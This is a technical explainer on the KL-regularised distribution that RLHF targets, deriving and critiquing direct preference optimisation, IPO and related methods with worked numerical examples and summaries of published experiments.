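# DPO, reward distillation and controlled decoding as ways to sample from the distribution RLHF aims at

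## The distribution RLHF aims at, and why it is hard to sample

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. Given a prompt and the response so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RLHF shifts probability towards responses that people rate highly, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original.

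With that penalty, the exact solution to the training problem is a specific probability distribution over responses. This distribution can be written in one line of algebra, but sampling a response from it is much harder. Reinforcement learning approximates it by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), reward distillation and controlled decoding approximate it without a reinforcement learning loop.

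### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the usual RLHF pipeline. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and use supervised fine-tuning to train it further on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summarisation. The result is the reference model, π_ref, which gives response y the probability π_ref(y|x) after prompt x. The developers then sample pairs of responses from this model and ask people which response in each pair is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score r(x,y). Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning against that score.

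People do not answer such questions consistently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. The standard account of the labels is therefore a probabilistic one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has an underlying reward, and that a person prefers y1 to y2 with probability

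P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x,y1)) / [exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2))] = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the labelled pairs, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one they turned down. This makes the observed labels as probable as possible. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so the labels leave the overall level of the reward open: adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

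Korbak and colleagues explain why training a language model only to maximise average reward leads it to collapse onto one response. If one response has the highest reward, any probability on another lowers the average, so the optimal model gives that response every time. Perfect exploration or a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the collapsed model is the optimal solution to the training objective. In practice, the collapse appears as repetitive and less fluent text, which researchers have seen in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and adds that a penalty only counteracts the pressure towards collapse, so its strength needs careful tuning.

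Collapsing onto a single response might not be a fault if that response were truly the best. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a document summarised may want only the best summary. They reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. Rafailov and colleagues give a more practical reason to stay close to the reference model, which applies even when a user wants a single answer. The reward model was trained on the reference model's responses, so its scores are accurate only for similar responses.

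RLHF measures the distance from the reference model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the average E runs over responses y drawn from the new model π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The objective subtracts it from the average reward:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The number β is the price of moving away from the reference model. A small β makes movement cheap.

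### The optimum, step by step

Take one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). Moving it inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))].

The lower part of this fraction is the reference probability of y, reweighted by the exponential of its reward. These reweighted numbers do not add up to one. Their sum is the partition function,

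Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), with the sum over all responses y,

and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now replace π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) in the objective with Z π*(y). The constant Z comes out of the average, and what remains is a KL divergence:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible model is therefore π*, and its score is β log Z. π* is the aligned distribution, or tilted distribution, that RLHF aims at. Rafailov and colleagues derive it this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, and solving for π(y).

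The last line of the derivation shows that any model's score falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the model's KL divergence from π*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this to treat optimising the objective and sampling from π* as one problem. The reward's undetermined level does not affect π*, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies Z and every term in it by the same factor.

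### Four responses

To illustrate the tilt, suppose that β = 1 and that a prompt has only four possible responses, each two tokens long: A1, A2, B1 and B2.

| Response | π_ref | exp(r) | π_ref × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.200 |
| A2 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.356 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.222 |
| B2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.222 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.25 | 1 |

The reference model rarely produces A2, the response with the highest reward, and π* makes it about seven times as likely. B1 and B2 have a higher reward than A1 but still lose a little probability, because a response gains probability only if its weight exp(r/β) exceeds Z, the average weight under the reference model. B1 and B2 each have a weight of 2, and Z is 2.25. The chance that the first token is A rises from 0.50 under the reference model to 0.556 under π*.

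The reference model scores 0.49 on the objective, all of it from reward, because its divergence from itself is zero. The aligned distribution has an average reward of 1.29 and a divergence penalty of 0.48, so it scores 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25. A model that always answered A2 would get the highest possible reward, 2.77, but its divergence from the reference model would be 3.00, so it would score −0.22, which is lower than the reference model's score.

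The target's concentration depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5 the weights become 1, 256, 4 and 4, and A2 gets 84% of the probability. At β = 2 it gets 15%. With a low β, the target can be nearly as concentrated as the collapsed distribution the penalty is meant to prevent. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward, reference model, type of penalty and its strength jointly determine the target's shape, and that common settings make it concentrated. If a model trained with a low β gives little variety, its training may have correctly optimized the objective.

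### The formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution, multiplies it by a measure of how well each possibility fits some evidence, and rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the measure of fit, Z is the rescaling constant and π* is the posterior. In some cases the reading is literal. If β = 1 and r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive, then π* is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also identifies the training objective with variational inference, a standard technique that searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as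 the general proof that justifies variational inference.

On this view, β sets the strength of the update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth, while a strong one gives a modest update. The paper casts doubt on the equivalence when developers constrain the divergence only indirectly, such as by stopping training early. It also treats results about the limit of training as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

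Most usefully, this view separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it. Korbak and colleagues point out that either can fail without the other. The reward may misrepresent what people want, in which case even a perfect sample from π* is a bad response, or the reward may be sound and the approximation poor. The separation also lets us treat training and decoding as two ways to approximate the same target. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to bring π close to π*, whereas decoding methods leave the reference model unchanged and approximate samples from π* during generation.

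Proponents of the Bayesian view acknowledge its limits. A given network may be unable to represent the posterior. The view also offers little guidance on choosing training settings, and it does not explain the observation that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### Why direct sampling fails

The probability π*(y) of even one response depends on Z, which is a sum over every response the model could give. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that Rohatgi and colleagues use in their experiments, chooses from about 150,000 tokens, so it has more than 10^165 possible responses of 32 tokens. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) points out that each prompt has its own partition function, so the sum for one prompt can't be reused for another.

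Since Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, one could estimate it from a sample. The estimate is right on average but varies widely between samples, because rare responses with high rewards can contribute much of the total. In the example, A2 contributes 0.80 of Z's total of 2.25 but appears in only one draw out of twenty on average. About 60% of batches of ten draws contain no A2, and those batches give an estimate of roughly 1.5.

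Rejection sampling produces exact draws from π* without the value of Z. It draws a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and draws again after each rejection. The accepted responses follow π* because their probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). However, it can take many draws to get one accepted response. The average number equals the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses, which for the four responses is 0.356/0.05, or about 7.

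For realistic text, the number can be enormous. Even if π* at most doubles the probability of any token compared with the reference model, the ratio for a whole response can double with every token and exceed four billion after 32 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Responses that passed an automatic check received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. Of 10,000 responses, 6 passed. At that rate, a sampler that keeps only passing responses would discard more than 1,600 drafts on average for each one it returned.

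Let C be a bound on the ratio π*/π_ref. In general, any procedure that can only draw whole responses and look up their rewards needs a number of reward evaluations that grows in proportion to C. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this by hiding a random set of rewarded responses among many equally likely ones. The hidden set makes up a fraction 10/C of all responses, and β is small enough that π* places more than 90% of its probability there. A procedure that checks C/40 responses has at most a one-in-four chance of finding any member of the set. Most of the time, its observations are therefore the same as if no response had any reward, and it has no basis for sampling differently.

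### The exact rule for each token

Language models write one token at a time, so it is natural to ask what probability π* gives to each next token. The answer depends on the soft value of a prefix. For a partial response s, let

V(s) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might complete s. For a complete response, V is the reward itself.

The probability that a draw from π* begins with s is the sum of π*(y) over all responses y that begin with s. Each of these has reference probability π_ref(s) times the probability of its completion. Taking π_ref(s) out of the sum leaves the average in the definition of V:

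π*(s) = π_ref(s) exp(V(s)/β) / Z.

The same formula holds for s followed by a token z. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that z comes next, and Z cancels:

π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp(V(s,z)/β) / exp(V(s)/β).

The denominator is the same for every candidate z, so

π*(z|s) ∝ π_ref(z|s) exp(V(s,z)/β).

In the example, the reference model continues A with 1 nine times in ten and with 2 otherwise. The average weight after A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5, and after B it is 2. The soft values are the logarithms of these averages, 0.92 and 0.69. The reference model gives each first token a probability of 0.5, so the rule weights A and B 1.25 to 1, and the probability of A is 1.25/2.25 = 0.556, which matches the table. After A, the weights for 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 1.6, so 2 follows A with probability 1.6/2.5 = 0.64. Multiplying this by 0.556 recovers the overall probability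 of A2, 0.356.

Sampling would be easy with exact soft values. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, observe that the work of drawing a response would then grow only in proportion to its length. But each soft value is an average over all possible completions, and the token rule requires one for every candidate token at every step. Zhao and colleagues describe the target as non-causal because the reward depends on the finished response, so the right probability for the first token depends on everything that could come after it. The soft value of the empty prefix is β log Z, so the token rule replaces one intractable sum with a similar sum at each prefix. These sums get smaller as the response nears its end, but the choices that commit it to a particular course may come early, when the sums are still large.

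Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, samples responses from the model being trained, scores each with r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and adjusts the model in small steps to raise the average score. It does not need Z or exact soft values, but it must keep generating new responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that this kind of training can only estimate the KL term from those responses.

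The alternatives to PPO use the structure of the formula. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses by the ratio of their probabilities. For example, π* makes A2 1.6 times as likely as B1, because 0.80 is 1.6 times 0.50. DPO and reward distillation build their training losses on such comparisons. Controlled decoding starts from the token rule and replaces the exact soft value with a learned score.

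| Route | What it takes in | What it trains | How it avoids Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of responses with preference labels | The language model | Z cancels between two responses to the same prompt |
| Reward distillation | Responses with a reward model's scores | The language model | Z cancels between two responses to the same prompt |
| Controlled decoding | A frozen reference model and a reward model's scores | A separate scorer for partial responses | It rescales over the candidates for the next token or block, never over all responses |

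## Direct preference optimisation: fitting the model to preference labels

DPO trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without the separate reward model used in the usual pipeline. This is possible because comparing any language model with the reference model gives an implied reward function, the one for which that model would be the aligned distribution. DPO adjusts the language model until its implied reward fits the labels.

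### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the aligned distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solve it for the reward. Dividing by π_ref(y), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is easy to compute, because it needs only the probabilities that two models give to one response. The second term contains the intractable sum Z, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from the reward differences that Bradley–Terry uses:

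r(y1) − r(y2) = β log(π*(y1)/π_ref(y1)) − β log(π*(y2)/π_ref(y2)).

In the four-response example with β = 1, π* makes A2 7.11 times as likely as the reference model does, and B1 0.889 times as likely. The implicit rewards are the logarithms of these ratios, 1.96 and −0.12. The true rewards are 2.77 and 0.69, so each implicit reward is too low by 0.81, which is log Z. A2's reward exceeds B1's by 2.08 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer A2 eight times out of nine.

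DPO replaces π* with a trainable model π and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. Its loss is

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],

where the average runs over the labelled pairs. This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of r. The developers can minimise it by ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, without generating any responses during training.

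Writing the reward in this form does not restrict which preferences the method can fit. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every set of interchangeable rewards has a member, the one for which Z equals 1, that takes the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is a probability distribution.

The standard procedure draws the labelled responses from the reference model, although the derivation does not require this. Developers who use a public dataset often do not have the model that produced its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

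### What a training step changes

Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))].

Training moves against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) weights each pair's update. At the start, the model equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the rejected response's implicit reward is later higher than the preferred one's by 3, the pair's weight is 0.95, and if it is lower by 3, the weight is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

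The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. A model can therefore give a higher implicit reward to the preferred response and still be more likely to produce the rejected one, if the reference model strongly favoured the rejected one.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and trained it to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and to label the preferred response in each pair. They made 22 training runs with several methods and penalty strengths, and every 100 steps they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

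DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. The aligned distribution earns the most reward possible for a given divergence, so PPO's lower reward means it had not found the optimum of its own objective.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, starting from the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Both models used a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always chooses its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, DPO's quality fell less, while PPO's could fall to that of the base model. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

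To check GPT-4's judgement, the researchers asked people to compare the two models' summaries. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them on 67% or 70% of these comparisons, depending on the prompt, and people agreed with one another on 65%.

For single-turn dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO did about as well as, or better than, drawing 128 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 rated above the dataset's preferred ones. The comparison with PPO was weak here because the public PPO model they tried did no better than the untuned base model. They used the best of 128 responses as a rough substitute for PPO.

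Only the sentiment test measured the trade-off between reward and divergence that defines the aligned distribution. The win rates in the other tests show that people or GPT-4 liked the responses, and a model at temperature 0 does not sample from its distribution. DPO still spread quickly because the method was simple and the results were good enough. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that adopted it.

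### When the minimum is the aligned distribution

Suppose that many annotators label the same pair and a fraction p of them prefer y1. Let u be the model's implicit reward for y1 minus its implicit reward for y2. The average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u).

The derivative of the loss with respect to u is σ(u) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(u) = p. Under Bradley–Terry, p = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), so the best u equals the true reward gap.

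The labels that go against the majority keep u finite. For A2 and B1, eight annotators in nine choose A2. The average loss is 0.69 at u = 0 and falls to 0.35 at the true gap of 2.08. It rises again to 0.56 at u = 5, because the model is then far too confident that the ninth annotator will also choose A2.

If the pairs link every response to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, these gaps determine all the ratios π(y)/π_ref(y) up to a common factor. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes that factor and leaves π* as the only solution.

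DPO therefore recovers π* if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are unlimited labels on pairs that link all the responses, some setting of the model's parameters produces π*, and training finds the minimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) both prove versions of this result. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

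### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have one label, or at most a few, for each pair. With a single label, p is 1 and the loss on the pair is −log σ(u). The model can always lower this loss by widening the gap u, so the loss has no minimum at any finite u. It is 0.12 at a gap of 2.08, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Even unlimited labels would not create a finite minimum if annotators were unanimous, because Bradley–Terry can represent a preference with probability 1 only as an infinite difference in reward.

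Fisch and colleagues prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response, then at every global minimum of the DPO loss, the probability ratio between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model, goes to infinity. This holds for any β. The gap u is β times a difference in log-ratios, so β affects only how far the probabilities must move to reach a given u, and hence how quickly training approaches this extreme.

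In RLHF, the KL penalty stops the model from moving too far from the reference model when rewards are finite. A reward model trained on single labels can also learn unbounded gaps between scores, but developers can keep the scores finite by regularising it or stopping its training early. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that removing the separate reward model also removes this source of regularisation.

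A preferred response can remain unlikely even when the ratio is infinite. Fisch and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model reaches the minimum as long as the rejected responses lose all their probability and each preferred response keeps some, however little. The rest can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

In the example, suppose that β = 1 and that the dataset has one label, which prefers A2 to A1. The aligned distribution has a loss of 0.06. Another model gives A2 a probability of 0.0001, gives A1 a probability of 10^−12, and splits the rest between B1 and B2. This model produces the preferred response 500 times less often than the reference model does, but its loss is only about one billionth because it reduces the probability of A1 by a much larger factor.

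Fisch and colleagues also show how gradient descent can reach such a point, using a bag-of-words model, which chooses each word independently and ignores word order. The vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally probable at the start, and the preferred output is "the cat sat" while the rejected one is "the dog sat". Because "the" and "sat" appear in both outputs, they cancel in the gradient, and each step only raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". As "cat" becomes more probable, less probability remains for "the" and "sat", which are also in the preferred output.

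At the start, the model produces "the cat sat" with probability 1.6%. This rises briefly to 2.2%, then falls to 0.19% by the time the score of "cat" has risen by 3 and that of "dog" has fallen by 3. At that point, the model writes "cat cat cat" 75% of the time, and the loss with β = 1 has dropped from 0.69 to 0.002. Fisch and colleagues prove the general pattern, in which an upper bound on the preferred output's probability falls during training and probability moves towards outputs made only of the words that most distinguish the preferred output from the rejected one.

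The effect is strongest when the two outputs are similar. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because similar pairs may degenerate while the model still underfits pairs that differ more. The bag-of-words proof does not directly apply to transformers, which take word order and context into account, but Fisch and colleagues cite several studies in which the probability of preferred responses fell during real DPO training.

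A drop in the probability of a preferred response can be correct. Under the aligned distribution with β = 1, B1 drops from 0.25 to 0.222 even though people prefer it to A1. A drop is a sign of degeneration only when it is larger than π* requires, and the loss on single labels does not limit how large it can be.

The 2023 sentiment experiment had labels of this kind, since the classifier always labelled the more positive response as preferred. DPO still did well, even though its loss had no finite minimum. The measurements came from checkpoints during training, which suggests that a model can pass close to a good solution long before it reaches a degenerate one.

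### IPO as a reply

Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to avoid unbounded rewards. IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response would beat another one drawn from a fixed distribution. With a penalty of strength τ, its target is

π_IPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y)/τ),

where P(y) is that average probability of winning. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with a different reward. Since P(y) lies between 0 and 1, even a response that always wins has a finite weight, and no response that the reference model can produce drops to zero.

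A derivation like DPO's leads to a squared loss,

(log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2τ))².

On a single label, this loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is 1/(2τ), and it increases if the difference grows beyond that. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO needs no Bradley–Terry assumption and describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

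However, IPO's target distribution differs from π*. In the four-response example, with opponents drawn from the reference model, A1 wins 39% of the time, B1 and B2 win 56%, and A2 wins 89%. A2's lead over A1 is therefore about 3.1 times B1's lead over A1, compared with 4 times in the original rewards. Changing τ multiplies all the leads by the same factor, so no choice of τ makes IPO's target equal to π*.

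Fisch and colleagues point out that using the same target gap for every label causes another oddity. Suppose that people prefer y2 to y1, and y3 to y2. IPO places each response one target gap above the last, so y3 ends up two gaps above y1. Adding a label that y3 beats y1 should strengthen the case for y3, but the best fit then puts y3 only 1.33 gaps above y1.

One can also keep DPO's loss and add a penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), that becomes large when the model almost stops producing something the reference model produces. Fisch and colleagues show that a simplified version of this penalised loss has a finite optimum. Their main remedy is reward distillation, which trains on a reward model's finite scores.

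### Responses that never appear in a pair

Now suppose that labels are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry, but A2 never appears in a pair. The comparisons among A1, B1 and B2 fix the ratio of their probabilities at 0.45 to 0.50 to 0.50. The loss is the same for any probability q of A2, as long as the other three share the remaining 1 − q in that ratio.

| Probability of A2 | A1 | B1 | B2 | Note |
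|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.345 | Never produces the best response |
| 0.05 | 0.295 | 0.328 | 0.328 | Same as the reference model for A2 |
| 0.356 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.222 | The aligned distribution for β = 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | Produces A2 almost every time |

The last model is far from the reference model, with a KL divergence of about 2.9. The RLHF objective would subtract β times that amount from its score, whatever reward A2 had. In DPO, β only scales the comparisons between responses in the dataset, so it does not penalise a change in A2's probability. The same would be true if A2 were the worst response instead of the best. In a real network, q depends on the starting point and on how updates for the other responses affect the parameters that also produce A2.

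Even a dataset that includes every response can fail to determine the whole distribution. If annotators compare A1 only with A2, and B1 only with B2, the labels determine the ratio within each pair but not the total probability of the A responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement as a graph, with responses as points and comparisons as lines. The lines must connect all the points into a single network for the comparisons to determine the whole distribution. Drawing new responses from the model during training can fill in some of the missing connections, as the later section on fixed and fresh data discusses.

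### When no parameter setting gives the aligned distribution

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so in general it cannot represent every distribution over responses. If it cannot represent π*, training can only approximate it, and DPO and reinforcement learning define the best approximation differently. Maximising the RLHF objective finds the available model with the smallest KL(π‖π*). Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO instead minimises the mismatch between true and predicted preference probabilities, summed over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. Both measures are zero at π*, but when π* is not available, different models can minimise them.

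Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a1, a2 and a3, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can therefore raise the probability of a1 relative to a3 only by lowering that of a2. The best response is a2, so θ should be negative.

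Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between a1 and a3. People prefer a1, and DPO fits their preference by making θ positive, which lowers the probability of a2. The table gives the outcome for β = 5, with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and exact minimisation.

| Method and data | θ | a1 | a2 | a3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
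| Best model for the RLHF objective | −0.11 | 0.297 | 0.371 | 0.332 | 1.04 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs a1 and a3 | 0.20 | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs a1 and a2 | −0.10 | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 1.03 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.09 | 0.305 | 0.362 | 0.333 | 1.03 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO leaves the model worse than the reference model. Maximising the RLHF objective cannot do this if the reward is accurate, because the reference model is one of the candidates. The example needs an extreme dataset and a very restricted model, but it does not need noise, too few labels or a response the reference model rarely produces. With balanced pairs, DPO comes close to the best available model, so the size of the problem in practice depends on how the dataset's pairs interact with the network's limits.

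Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO to fix the mismatch. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty keeps the offsets close to the set of reward changes that would not affect the RLHF solution. The offsets, rather than the model's parameters, can then account for the part of the reward that the model cannot represent. The supporting theory covers the case of large β, where the model stays near the reference.

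They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25% correctly. DPO raised this to 27%, IPO to 32% and AuxDPO to 39%. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 47% and AuxDPO 52%. However, accuracy on these questions does not measure distance from π*, and the offsets might also help by absorbing errors in individual labels.

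Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO when either the language model or the reward model is too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent π*, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. Drawing fresh responses for DPO does not always close this gap. If the language model can represent π* but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the advantage reverses, because DPO does not use the faulty reward model. This case is also realistic. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known RLHF system that paired a 175-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

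They also find a difference when both models are adequate but labels are limited. In their example, the reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n labels, a reward model trained to find a few relevant features has an error that shrinks roughly as k log d / n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, these are 92/n and 10,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO expresses the reward through a language model's probabilities, which no longer depend on only a few features.

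These results favour RLHF only to the extent that reinforcement learning reaches the optimum. In the 2023 sentiment experiment, PPO did not reach it even when trained on the true reward.

### Does the equivalence depend on ranking?

Yang and colleagues argue for a further condition. In their account, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if π* gives the preferred response in every pair more probability than the rejected one. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let Δr be the difference in their rewards. The formula for π* gives

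δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, δ* is negative and π* also favours that response. Yang and colleagues conclude that in this case DPO optimises a fundamentally different objective from RLHF.

In the four-response example, if β rises to 2 and the rewards stay fixed, the aligned distribution gives A1 a probability of 0.332 and B1 a probability of 0.261, although people prefer B1 to A1 two times out of three. The reference model's log-ratio for B1 over A1 is −0.588. The difference in reward adds 0.693/2 = 0.347, so δ* is −0.241 and the condition fails.

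With unlimited labels, two thirds of the labels on this pair favour B1 and one third favour A1. As before, the average loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the true one:

β(δ_θ − δ_ref) = Δr,

where δ_θ belongs to the model in training. Solving for δ_θ gives −0.588 + 0.347 = −0.241, exactly the value for π*. The loss there is 0.637. A model that gave B1 and A1 equal probability would have a loss of 0.661. So DPO's minimum is still the aligned distribution, with A1 ranked above B1. The sign of δ* plays no part in the calculation, and the recovery proofs by Gopalan and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues include no ranking condition. As a statement about DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, the claim by Yang and colleagues is wrong.

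The error arises because Yang and colleagues count only the labels in which the preferred response wins and omit those from annotators who chose the other one. They argue that π* does not minimise DPO's loss when the condition fails, because widening the gap on the offending pair lowers the loss. But without the omitted labels, widening the gap lowers the loss on any pair, including pairs that meet the condition, so the same argument would rule out equivalence in every case. In an appendix, they accept that the substitution behind DPO's derivation holds whatever the sign of δ*. Their argument applies to training with one label per pair, where DPO overshoots π* whether or not π* ranks the preferred response first.

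A model can match the RLHF optimum without ranking preferred responses above rejected ones, because the optimum itself may not rank them that way. The KL penalty keeps the optimum close to the reference model, and a larger β keeps it closer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) finds the same problem with IPO. If the reference model's log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response is below −1/(2τ), a model with zero loss still ranks the rejected response higher.

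Yang and colleagues report that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard dataset at β = 0.1, π* would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. This figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the average value of Δr/β was 0.20, so the average reward gap was only 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, that means annotators choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. If the reward model's scale understates how strongly people prefer one response, the 45.5% figure is too high. Second, the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. Some of the "wrong" rankings may therefore reflect a longer preferred response.

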